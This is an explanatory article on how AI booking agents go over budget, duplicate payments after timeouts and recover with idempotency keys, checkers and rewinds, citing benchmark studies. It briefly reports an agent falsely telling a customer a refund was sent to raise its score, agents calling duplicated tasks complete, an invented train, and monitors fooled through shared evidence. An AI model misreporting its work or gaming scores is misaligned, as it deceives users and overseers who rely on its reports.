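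The harness can fix the conditions at the start by storing all of them outside the model's input, as it does with the €2,400 limit, and checking them with its own code. For the holiday, these would include Budapest from 15 to 18 May and no non-refundable purchases without approval, so the code would reject a payment for a hotel in Budapest from 14 May. Compaction cannot remove these conditions. But if the model records the conditions itself and makes the same counting mistake, the code will enforce the wrong date. The dates should therefore come from the user, or the user should at least see them before the agent spends anything.

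A simpler version keeps a separate list of the user's restrictions and adds it to the model's input after every compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* tested a small model that built such a list from the user's messages alone. The list captured 90–95% of the restrictions, and with it the main model chose the permitted action on 93–96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Chen's version put the exact rule back after each compaction, and violations fell to zero. Neither method forces the agent to obey, and the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder show why code should also enforce a payment rule.

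The stored conditions have to change when the user's plans change. In the conference-trip test by Zhu and colleagues, the task description showed the correct dates as soon as the correction arrived, so an agent that had missed the correction could have recovered by rereading the description.

To record where facts came from, the harness attaches a source to every date, price and name the agent stores. 14 May would be labelled "calculated by the agent, step 8", while 15 May would link to the Vienna hotel's confirmation. A rule could then block any payment that relies on a date with no link to the user or a seller. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives an example from a simulated airline, where the source of a cancellation is the customer's instruction to go ahead with it for that particular reservation.

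Requiring sources is especially useful against invented facts. In one trip from *PIVOT* (2026), a user wanted a train between 6 and 7 in the morning, but the agent's search found only a 16:30 train. The agent made up a 06:40 train and built an itinerary around it with five errors, including a visit to a sight after closing time. A harness that required a source would have rejected the 06:40 train because it appeared in no search result. But an agent can still misread a real figure, as with the $317 hotel price in the Fort Lauderdale case.

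Re-reading could catch that mistake. Just before payment, the harness compares the dates, total and cancellation terms in the seller's fresh quote with the plan. A total of $634 for two nights would have exposed the error. In another case from *PIVOT*, an agent had chosen a return flight that landed at 21:40, although the user wanted to arrive between 14:00 and 18:00. Three new tool calls were enough to find a suitable flight and rebuild the itinerary. But re-reading the Budapest hotel's page would not catch the wrong date, because the hotel has a room on 14 May. The agent would have to re-read the Vienna booking as well.

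Before the harness allows a payment, a separate model can check the user's request and the sellers' confirmations for conflicts like this across the whole trip. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system with a similar division of work, in which one model sets a small task, another carries it out, and a third inspects the result with read-only tools. After each round, the harness keeps the checked results and discards the working record, so old mistakes are less likely to spread.

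The best of the six checking models that Rahman and colleagues tested correctly identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Checking a payment is easier, because the model only has to detect that two dates conflict and doesn't have to find the cause right away. Still, the result is a good reason not to take the 74% as a likely success rate.

### Checkers that make the same mistake

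The main objection to a checking model is that it may be wrong in the same cases as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models do tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying design. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

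P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ measures how strongly their errors coincide. Suppose an agent and a checker each accept 10% of wrong dates. If their errors are independent, 1% of wrong dates get past both. If ρ is 0.36, the share rises to 4.2%.

Using a checker from a different model family helped little in tests with 15 open models. Gorbett and colleagues, who read each model's judgement from its internal activity, found an average ρ of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second way of reading the models, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example with wrong dates, lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce the share that gets through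 from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 5% of wrong dates would reduce it to 2.9%.

These tests gave both models the same claims, but a checker can also receive different evidence from the agent, which probably matters more for bookings. A checker that sees the agent's plan will find 14 May in the plan, the search and the quote, and may well approve the payment. It has to work out the dates itself if it sees only the user's request and the sellers' confirmations.

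Wang and colleagues cite Luca Zanolini's 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence that they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

Ordinary code could catch the Budapest mistake without a second model, by rejecting two hotel bookings for the same guests on the same night.

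## How agents go over budget

Overspending is harder for code to catch than a double-booked night because some trip costs don't appear on any confirmation until after the agent has paid.

Suppose the couple moves the holiday to a week when flights cost more and hotels slightly less. The limit is still €2,400. The agent finds everything for €2,310, concludes that it has €90 to spare, and starts buying.

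| Item | Price | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | €860 | €860 |
| Hotels | €1,120 | €1,980 |
| Trains | €210 | €2,190 |
| Museum tickets | €120 | €2,310 |
| Local taxes and fees | €96 | €2,406 |
| Luggage | €80 | €2,486 |

The trip ends up €86 over the limit, although the agent read every price correctly.

### Where the extra money goes

Here the agent goes over budget because the first quote leaves out some charges. Sellers compete on the price in the search results, so luggage fees, city taxes and resort fees (compulsory nightly charges that some hotels add to the room rate) often appear only at checkout or later. Hotels may collect city tax at the front desk. If the travellers pay the €96 on arrival, the agent charges only €2,390 to its card, and a €2,400 cap on that card would not block any purchase. The harness has to count what the user will owe as well as what the agent has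 paid.

Prices also change between search and payment. When the harness compares fresh quotes with the old prices, it has to check the total as well as each item. If the code accepts any rise below 5% and all six purchases have gone up by 4%, the total rises from €2,310 to €2,402 without a warning.

An agent can also misread what a price covers, as when the agent planning the Fort Lauderdale trip took the hotel's price for one night as the price for two. Train fares are often per person. If the agent records a fare of €105 per person as the total for both travellers, it will overestimate the remaining budget by €105. An agent can also confuse currencies. Almost any check would catch 140,000 Hungarian forints read as euros, but a price in dollars can look plausible when read as euros because the two currencies are close in value. Even if the agent converts a price correctly, it can leave out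 the card's foreign-transaction fee. A 3% fee would add €22.50 to hotels in Budapest and Prague that cost €750 together.

An agent can go over budget by failing to count money lost on cancelled bookings. Suppose it books a non-refundable room in Budapest for €350, notices the date is wrong, and replaces it with another €350 room. The user has paid €700 for the two rooms, but an agent that adds up only current bookings counts €350. The conference-trip test by Zhu and colleagues accounts for this by counting fares lost through cancellation towards its limit.

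Sometimes an agent has the correct total and still goes over budget. It may treat a limit in its input as one preference among several, so that a €2,440 trip with better flight times looks like a reasonable compromise. GPT-5.6 recognised nearly all the impossible requests in TREK, so strong models can treat a budget as firm, at least when they submit a whole plan at once. An agent can also commit to a payment it has no means of making, as in the Manchester catering order. Users add to the problem when they write "around €2,400", which could mean a ceiling or a rough target. The agent should find out which before it buys anything.

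### Buying too early

A harness that checks each purchase against the money left would not have prevented the €86 overrun. The flights cost €860 of the €2,400 budget, the hotels €1,120 of the remaining €1,540, the trains €210 of €420, the tickets €120 of €210, and luggage €80 of the last €90. Each of these purchases would have passed the check, but the hotels then asked for another €96 when only €10 was left.

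How much the agent can do about the extra charges depends on when it discovers them. The next table covers the case where it chose only non-refundable rates, perhaps because they were cheapest.

| When the agent discovers the charges | Still to buy, at the quoted prices | Saving needed on those purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying anything | €2,310 | 4% |
| After the flights | €1,450 | 6% |
| After the flights and hotels | €330 | 26% |
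| After the flights, hotels and trains | €120 | 72% |

Saving 4% might only require a different departure time, while saving 72% means giving up most of the museum tickets. Once the agent has bought everything, the couple could save €80 by travelling without checked luggage, but they would still be €6 over budget.

A better check includes the purchases still to come. Before each payment, the harness would calculate

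T = paid + owed − refunded + R

Here R is the lowest price, with taxes and fees, at which the agent could still buy everything left on the list, including the next purchase. The agent should pay only if T is at most €2,400. If the cheapest version of this trip costs €2,486, T is €86 too high before the first payment, when stopping costs nothing. The harness should subtract a refund only when the money arrives, since sellers can take weeks to pay or refuse to.

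R is an estimate, so it can be wrong. If the agent books rooms with free cancellation, it can still swap them for cheaper ones if the train fares turn out higher than expected. Free cancellation often costs more, though, and a tight budget may not cover the extra €15 or €20 a room.

### Why separate limits don't protect the whole trip

Some people would divide the budget instead, with perhaps €900 for flights, €1,150 for hotels and €350 for everything else. If software enforces all three limits and every charge counts toward one of them, the total cannot exceed €2,400. But the agent would then reject a €920 flight even if the hotels cost €100 less than their limit. And a charge that isn't counted toward any limit, such as city tax, can still push the trip over budget.

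When an agent has to plan with estimated prices, it might judge that each part of a trip will probably stay within its limit and conclude that the whole trip will too. But a trade fair or a school holiday raises the prices of flights, rooms and tours at the same time, so the parts tend to go over together.

Suppose the agent expects to pay €800 for flights and €1,000 for hotels, with standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread) of €80 and €100. Everything else costs a fixed €420. The expected total is €2,220, which leaves €180 for price rises. The standard deviation of the total is

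σ = √(σ_f² + σ_h² + 2ρσ_fσ_h)

where σ_f and σ_h are the spreads for flights and hotels, and ρ is the correlation between them. It is 0 if the two prices are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The percentages below assume that prices follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between flight and hotel prices | Spread of the total | Chance of staying within €2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €128 | 92% |
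| 0.5 | €156 | 88% |
| 1 | €180 | 84% |

A user who wants a 90% chance of staying within the limit should accept this trip only if the prices are nearly unrelated. An agent that assumes the prices are nearly unrelated will always accept the trip, even when they are not.

Giving each part its own safety margin leads to the opposite mistake. The flights have a 90% chance of costing at most €903, and the hotels have a 90% chance of costing at most €1,128. Adding the fixed €420 gives €2,451, which is over the limit. The agent would therefore turn the trip down, even though the total would have a 92% chance of staying within the limit if the flight and hotel prices were unrelated.

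### A joint check on the total

Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, measured how large these mistakes become in trip planning. They combined three existing programs, of which one plans the daily schedule, one chooses the bookings and one packs the bags. The schedule includes paid attractions, so the first two programs spend from the same budget, but neither has access to the other's costs. The researchers made 2,728 requests covering 88 trips. Most requests had a budget, which ranged from 0.7 to 2 times the lowest budget at which their most thorough method could find a plan.

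The researchers' price model starts with three prices for each type of cost: low, middle and high (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). It fits a lognormal curve to them, which allows prices to rise further than they fall, and then adjusts for how far ahead the traveller books. A shared demand factor moves all the prices together, with a weight of 0.7 for flights and only 0.1 for travel documents. The price ranges are synthetic, although the researchers checked them against public sources.

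A plan must have at least a 90% chance of staying within the budget:

Pr(total cost ≤ budget) ≥ 0.9

In this study, a plan counts as "over the limit" if it has more than a 10% chance of going over budget, so it might still end up within budget.

Running the programs one after another produced a plan over budget in 20.7% of the requests for which an acceptable plan existed. The rate was 67% when the budget was the workable minimum and 4.5% when it was a quarter larger. In an earlier study, 83 people had chosen their own budgets, typically about one and a half times the minimum. Weighted to match those budgets, the rate was 5.2%. Most travellers would probably see this lower rate, but people who give an agent a strict limit may be the ones with little to spare, so their rate could be higher.

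Dividing the money in advance did not solve the problem, and no single split will suit every trip. When budgets were up to 10% above the minimum, reserving 5% for attractions led to an over-budget plan in 1% of requests, while reserving 30% did so in 43%.

The researchers' own system checks the total before each part of the plan. It draws 2,000 price scenarios and finds the amount that the total stays below in 90% of them. If that amount fits the budget, the programs run one after another. If it doesn't, the system plans the schedule and bookings together, trying cheaper options until the total fits, and packs the bags afterwards. It then tests the plan on 2,000 new scenarios and releases it only if the total exceeds the budget in at most 8.85% of them. The limit is below 10% to allow for sampling error.

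This system released 1,672 plans. A separate simulation with 100,000 scenarios per plan found none over the limit. The system refused 1,056 requests, and an exhaustive search of the same options confirmed that none had an acceptable plan.

Without the second set of scenarios, 22% of the released plans were over the limit. A system that picks the best of many plans using one sample of prices tends to pick plans that happened to look cheap in that sample. Almost all the failures exceeded the budget by no more than 2%. Leaving a 2% margin also removed them, which would mean planning the €2,400 holiday as though the limit were €2,352.

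When the system set its margin as if prices were unrelated, 92% of its plans were over the limit. When it gave each cost its own 90% bound, no plans were over the limit, but it found a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when it checked the costs together.

When the system refuses a request, it also looks for the smallest change to the budget, trip length or month that would make a plan possible. For the Vienna trip, an answer like "add €86, leave a day earlier or go in October" would be far more useful than a refusal.

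The clean record holds only if the price model is right. When Dev and colleagues made prices vary 25% more than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the plans still met the target of a 90% chance of staying within budget. Many plans were already close to the target, so a moderate increase in risk made them miss it. If costs follow a bell curve, for example, a plan with a 9% chance of going over budget would move to about 14%. The study did not compare any plan with what a traveller actually paid, so nobody yet knows how large the model's errors are.

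### How current models did with the same tools

Dev and colleagues also gave the job to three recent language models. Each received the 90% rule, the same planning programs as tools, and a tool that estimated the chance of exceeding the budget. The models answered 260 requests, of which 180 had an acceptable plan.

| Method | Released plans over the money limit | Possible requests with a valid plan | Median time |
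|---|---|---|---|
| Joint check | 0% | 100% | 2.4 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 69% | 77 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 67% | 84 seconds |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 61% | 278 seconds |
| Programs run one after another | 43% | 72% | 0.7 seconds |

Of these models' plans over the limit, 96% were within one percentage point of the allowed 10% risk, and few users would care whether the risk was 9.7% or 10.3%. The 18–30% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models overspend on that share of trips. It seems more serious that 8–13% of the plans broke a scheduling rule, such as opening hours, even though the tools had shown the models those rules.

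Adding a checker that could send a plan back for up to three revisions barely changed the shares over the limit, which became 15%, 19% and 28%. The checker used the same 2,000 price scenarios as the models' own cost tool, so it approved plans that the models had tuned to fit those scenarios.

Applying the joint system's test to new scenarios eliminated the overspending but left valid plans for only 32–41% of the possible requests. The models could not revise rejected plans, and might have done much better if they had known about the test and aimed for a larger margin.

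### Running a shop for months

Success at planning one trip is weak evidence that an agent can keep accounts over hundreds of transactions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. But its worst run ended with less than the original $500.

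Many failures began with a false belief about an order. An agent would assume that stock had arrived because the delivery date had come, try to sell it, and misread the error that followed. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not cluster around the point when the model's input reached its length limit, so the loss of earlier instructions cannot explain them all.

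In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The shop lost money. The agent gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and its worst loss came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. It had the cost information but did not check it before quoting a price.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weekly losses became rare. This was partly because the models were newer, and partly because the agent could now see what it had paid for each item and the developers required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, appointed as its chief executive, was less useful, and approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as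 it refused them.

Scores in the simulation have risen too. In *Vending-Bench 2*, which covers a year and also starts with $500, Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and stronger models have come out since. These agents are clearly better at staying solvent. A high balance is weaker evidence of good bookkeeping, though, because Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had sent a refund when it had actually decided to keep the money, which raised its score.

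### The agent's own running costs

Running an agent also costs money, because every model call has a fee, as do many of the services it uses. In the study by Dev and colleagues, planning a trip cost between $0.42 and $0.71 in model fees. That is little compared with the price of a €2,400 holiday, and even a hundred attempts would cost at most $71.

An agent that gets stuck can run up serious costs. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reported on a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company, Mandiant. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial-services company's agent was correcting anomalies in the company's accounts when it came across a damaged entry, and the tool it used to reformat the entry failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction and made more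 than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, which led to the $50,000 bill. No attacker was involved. The agent also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

The agent made at least four calls a second at an average of about $3.30 each, or more than $800 a minute. A person who checked the bill once an hour would have caught the problem too late. Churchill recommends having software check limits on total cost and call rate before each paid action. If the agent had stopped after 200 calls, the bill would have been around $670.

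Spending alerts can be even slower. In May 2026, an agent ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service in 24 hours while scanning a hobby computer network (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). It had rented five servers with 48 processors each for a job that a server costing $5–10 a month could have handled. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, notes that cloud billing lags an agent's spending by about a day, so an alert based on it might have arrived only after the agent had spent the full $6,531.

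A booking harness therefore needs two running totals, one for the user's purchases and one for the agent's computing costs. An agent that reaches its computing limit after buying the flights and one hotel leaves the user with half a trip. Before the first non-refundable payment, the harness should check that enough of the computing budget is left for the agent to finish booking.

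## When a booking call fails: duplicate charges, retries and cancellations

A running total of purchases is right only if it includes every payment that went through, and sometimes the harness has no way to determine which did. Suppose the agent sends the €390 payment for the hotel in Budapest and no reply comes back. The request may never have reached the seller, in which case there is no booking. The seller may have made the booking and charged the card, but the reply was lost. Or the request may still be on its way, perhaps queued in the hotel's reservation system, and could go through in a minute or in an hour. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't tell from the timeout whether the payment went through.

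People run into this too. In *AI Can Plan My International Trip*, Wu describes how Air Canada's website froze during payment for a flight. No confirmation email came, and a pending charge in the bank's app would not have proved that the airline had issued a ticket. Paying again could have bought a second ticket. Wu advises travelers to stop clicking, check their email and bank record, and then ask the airline whether the ticket exists.

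Expedia Group's *Common error responses*, written for companies that sell its hotels, cars and flights, says to expect up to 5–6% of booking calls to fail with a server error, and warns that the booking may still have gone through. Prioticket's *Timeout Handling* gives the same warning for ticket bookings. At a 5% failure rate, an agent making the holiday's six purchases has a 26% chance of at least one such error.

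Expedia gives no figure for how many of the failed calls produce a booking. If half of them did, an agent that repeated every failed call would duplicate 2.5% of its purchases. Duplicates of the €1,306 of non-refundable items would then lead to an expected loss of about €33, two and a half times the loss from getting 1% of those purchases wrong.

The agent can respond to the timeout in several ways, and the right one depends on what it cannot see.

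| Response | The request never executed | The booking exists, but the reply went missing | The request is still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | One booking | Two bookings | Two bookings |
| Give up | No booking | One booking the user doesn't know about | One booking the user doesn't know about |
| Check, and retry if nothing is there | One booking | One booking | Two bookings |
| Wait, check, and retry if nothing is there | One booking | One booking | One booking if the wait is long enough, otherwise two |

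Giving up after a failed booking call often leads to the same result as a retry, because the agent will usually book another hotel, and the user then pays for both if the first request goes through. A "sold out" reply to a second attempt is ambiguous, since the agent's own first request may have taken the last room. Expedia tells its partners to wait 90 seconds and look for a duplicate before they offer the traveller a different hotel.

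### 25,930 simulated failures

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) measured how agents handle these cases in 25,930 runs with nine models. The tasks were office operations, such as billing customers, refunding a duplicate charge, sending emails, opening support tickets and deploying software. None involved travel, and the billing tasks are the closest to a hotel payment. Each instruction ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform every action exactly once.

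The simulated services kept a hidden record of everything they did, and the grader counted duplicates from that record. If the agent made a charge twice and then refunded it, the grader still counted a duplicate. Li made selected requests fail in predetermined ways. After a timeout, the service might never execute the request, might already have executed it, or might execute it 90 seconds later. In other runs, the service returned an error message although it had done the work, or stopped halfway through a batch. In the case that was hardest to notice, the network delivered a request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message.

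The six strongest models almost always looked up the result before trying again. When a call timed out and only the reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. With misleading error messages, the rate was 8%. It rose to 56% when the request was still in transit and 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

| Model | A check could reveal the outcome | Request still on its way | Request delivered twice |
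|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The first column of results combines lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its runs, so Li left it out of the averages. The other figures are rough, and GPT-6 Astra's 25% could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 42%. Even so, a better model clearly helps in the first column. It makes no difference in the last column, where the agent gets no error and so has no reason to check anything.

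Waiting before retrying did not help the agents much either. In 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating a request that was still on its way, and every one of those runs ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of them involved services that took two or three minutes to list new entries. The agents waited out that delay from the moment of the error, but the original request arrived only after 90 seconds and took another two or three minutes to appear, so the list was still empty when they checked.

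The strongest models duplicated 13% of actions on a service with no list of past entries, compared with about 30% on services that had one. They trusted the list when there was one, but otherwise they usually asked Li's simulated operator, who could see the true records and answered within 15 simulated minutes. A real hotel receptionist would be less reliable than that operator, but asking one is still better than trusting an empty list.

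Users would seldom have learned about the duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Users who want to know whether they were charged twice should therefore check their card statement.

When Li removed the sentence asking for each action exactly once for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a check could settle, and from 58% to 71% for requests still on their way. Few travellers would think to write this sentence, so a booking harness should add it to every task.

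Some harnesses repeat failed calls automatically, before the model sees an error. This was the worst policy Li tested. It cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it turned every lost reply into a duplicate. A layer that checked before letting an identical request through helped the weakest model but backfired with GPT-6 Sol. After being told that the layer would check, the model asked the operator less often. When the original request was still in transit, its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer could not detect such requests either.

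### Why checking cannot settle it

Li proves that if the seller cannot recognise a repeated request, no amount of checking lets an agent guarantee a booking by a deadline without risking a duplicate. Suppose an agent always gets the room within ten minutes of a timeout. If the original request never executes, the agent must send another within those ten minutes. If the original is merely slow and will execute after an hour, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty list of bookings during those ten minutes, so it again sends a second request. The original then goes through later, and the agent ends up with two bookings.

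In symbols, a duplicate is certain whenever

δ > T + λ

where δ is the delay of the original request, T is the time within which the agent always finishes, and λ is how far the seller's list lags behind its bookings. The proof doesn't cover an agent that sometimes stops and asks, because such an agent doesn't always finish on its own.

If the seller guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the agent can wait Δ + λ and then check. Li tested this with a harness that assumed various maximum delays. The table shows the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once.

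| Assumed maximum delay | Real delay always 90 seconds | Real delay between 40 seconds and 2 hours | Average length of a run in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

Waiting therefore works very well when delays are short and known, but travel sellers give less definite times. According to Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests*, 98% of bookings take 30 seconds or less, and the company's error page allows up to five minutes for the slowest. Another version of that page gives 90 seconds, so a harness that relied on that version could check too early. Expedia's lookup returns "not found" both for bookings in progress and for bookings that failed.

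Duffel, which connects booking software to airlines and hotels, tells its customers to wait at least 130 seconds before treating a call as timed out, because airline and hotel systems can take 120 seconds to respond. Some confirmed bookings then take a couple of hours to appear in Duffel's records. An agent that checked after ten minutes could find no booking and buy the flights again, and Duffel notes that such payments are usually non-refundable.

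### How an idempotency key works

A seller can remove the ambiguity by accepting an idempotency key, a label that lets the seller recognise a repeated request. Before first trying to pay for the Budapest hotel, the harness creates a random label and saves it with the planned purchase. It then sends the €390 payment request with the label. If no reply comes, it resends the request with the same label.

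The harness can resend the request with the same label without knowing what happened to the first one. If the first request never arrived, the seller has not seen the label before, so it makes the booking. If it went through, the seller finds the label in its records and returns the original confirmation without charging the card again. If it is still on its way, whichever copy arrives first makes the booking and the other has no effect.

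Klarna, a payment company, gives an example of two requests to collect €10 each. Together they collect €20 if they have different keys or none, but only €10 if they have the same key, in which case both requests get the same response.

Li's second proof covers this case. It assumes that the seller carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Under these assumptions, an agent that repeats the request with the same key until it gets an answer causes exactly one execution. At most one copy can take effect because every copy carries the same key, and the agent keeps sending until one does.

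To measure the benefit, Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every action that could create a duplicate. This change alone cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the four models tested. They fell from 61% to 9% for requests still on their way and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being specifically told to. Runs were also much shorter than when agents waited, averaging about a minute even when the delays were long.

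The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent omitted or changed a key. In 432 cases, the agent repeated a slow request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% produced duplicates. Twice, an agent changed the key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates. The harness should therefore create the key and attach it to the first attempt, and the model should not be able to change it.

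Each planned purchase needs its own key, because a key that the harness computes from the details of the request can cause errors. If the two travellers need identical train tickets and the agent buys them separately, both requests would have the same key, so the seller would treat the second as a repeat and issue only one ticket. A retry can also create a second booking if the model spells a name differently, since the changed details would produce a new key.

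Support for idempotency keys is patchy. Expedia has the partner choose a reference number for each booking, and if a second request uses the same number, Expedia replies that the booking already exists. It can reply this way even while a lookup still returns "not found", so repeating the request with the same number can be more informative than looking up the booking. If the price has changed, the partner can get a fresh quote and keep the number. Duffel refuses a second order on an offer that a customer has already tried to book. PayPal stores keys only for a limited time and does not accept them on all its services. A harness that retries the next morning may duplicate the booking or payment if the seller no longer has the key.

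A key also works with only one seller. If the agent switches from Expedia to the hotel's own site, the hotel cannot recognise the reference number from Expedia. On a website built for people, the agent may be unable to attach a key, which leaves it in Wu's position. The harness should block a second click on the payment button, look for a confirmation in the user's email and account, and, if it finds none, ask the seller. Until someone confirms whether the payment went through, the harness should count the €390 as spent so that the agent doesn't use the same money for something else.

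### Retries in UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures the ability to recover from a failure separately from the ability to do the task. It runs each task twice under otherwise the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and counts a recovery only when the normal run succeeded. The main results cover 12 business tasks, including a subscription renewal and a bank transfer.

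Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of fault-free runs. When the reply to a completed action went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of fault-free runs. When the harness automatically repeated failed calls, their recovery rate was only 21.5%, and the repeated calls caused duplicates in 58% of their runs.

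These results look far worse than Li's 0.5% for the same kind of fault. Most of the gap probably comes from the harness, which retried failed calls up to three times, leaving the model little chance to check. Li found a similar drop with automatic retries.

Attaching keys raised recovery for the two stronger models to only 33.2%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise keys, recovery rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. In most of the remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

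The timing of the fault mattered as much as the method. Automatic retries recovered 78% of runs when the fault struck before the service had changed anything, but none when it struck halfway through a job with several parts, even with keys added. The researchers could test halfway faults on only four tasks. Checking first recovered 26% of those runs, all on a single task where the agent could see which part already existed. For example, a seller might issue the first ticket in an order for two train journeys and then crash. A key on each request would not issue the second ticket or cancel the first.

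### Restoring the agent does not cancel the booking

Software developers often restart a half-finished job from a saved copy. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a way to do the same. The system saves the agent's record and working files at each step. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the system restores the record and files from then. The agent also leaves itself a note about what went wrong.

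On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also had agents continue 50 failed runs, of which 30% recovered with rewinding and 8% without it.

Like any rewind, AgentRewind would not cancel a hotel booking, because it restores only the agent's record and its workspace files. One test by Zhuang and colleagues suggests that this could lower success rates. When the system restored the agent's record but not the files, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound. A booking agent that rewinds past a payment is in much the same position, because its record no longer matches what has happened. The test used engineering tasks, so the size of the effect may be different for travel.

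Rewinding an agent can also repeat a payment. If the harness restores the agent to a point just before it paid for a hotel room, its record shows the room as unpaid, so it may pay again. A key may not prevent this, because the model may generate a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer that reused a reference. The agent created a new reference after each restoration and repeated the transfer in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without a restoration. A harness should therefore keep its list of purchases and keys outside anything it restores, and show the agent that list after restoring it.

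### Cancelling as a repair

A committed booking can only be reversed by another action in the outside world, such as a cancellation or refund. Engineers call this a compensating action. For a trip with several purchases, the harness would record a compensating action for each purchase before making it, then run these actions in reverse order if the trip had to be called off.

There is little evidence on how well agents reverse earlier steps after a booking call fails. UndoBench left out methods that rely on compensating actions because its agents had no list of approved ways to reverse each step. It tested a method that logged the agent's actions but could not check the outside service or reverse anything. The two Llama models recovered in 43.9% of runs with this log and 42.8% with plain retries, which suggests that a log adds little without a way to check or reverse actions.

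*EvoUndo* (2026), by the same researchers, reports better results in a more favourable setting. Agents modified their own harnesses, and the system had to generate steps to reverse each change. Ordinary retries failed in all 197 difficult cases. Giving the system feedback about the software's actual state solved 38 of 48 cases in one group, and allowing a wider range of recovery steps solved 142 of 143 in another. Booking agents would probably do much worse, because an agent has far less control over an airline's refund policy than over its own software.

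On the holiday, compensating actions would work for some purchases and not others. If the agent books the Vienna hotel twice, it can cancel one booking for free. If it books the Budapest hotel twice, cancelling removes the extra room but doesn't return the €390, unless the seller agrees to treat the second charge as a mistake. The order of cancellations also matters, because an agent that cancels the flights first could lose €640 and then discover that it can't cancel the hotels.

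Cancellation requests can also time out, but they are safer to repeat than payments. A request to cancel booking 4711 can cancel it only once, and Expedia and Duffel both have an error message for a booking that is already cancelled. Repeating a cancellation is dangerous when the instruction doesn't identify a specific booking. If an agent looks up "the hotel in Vienna" after each timeout and cancels whatever it finds, it could cancel the duplicate on the first attempt and the real booking on the second. The harness should tie each cancellation to one booking reference and check that the real booking is still there.

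Changing a room booking often means buying a new one and cancelling the old one. The travellers can end up with no room if the agent cancels first and the new purchase fails, or with two if it buys first and the cancellation fails. Buying first is usually better when the old booking has free cancellation, the cancellation deadline is not close, and the card can cover both bookings for a while.

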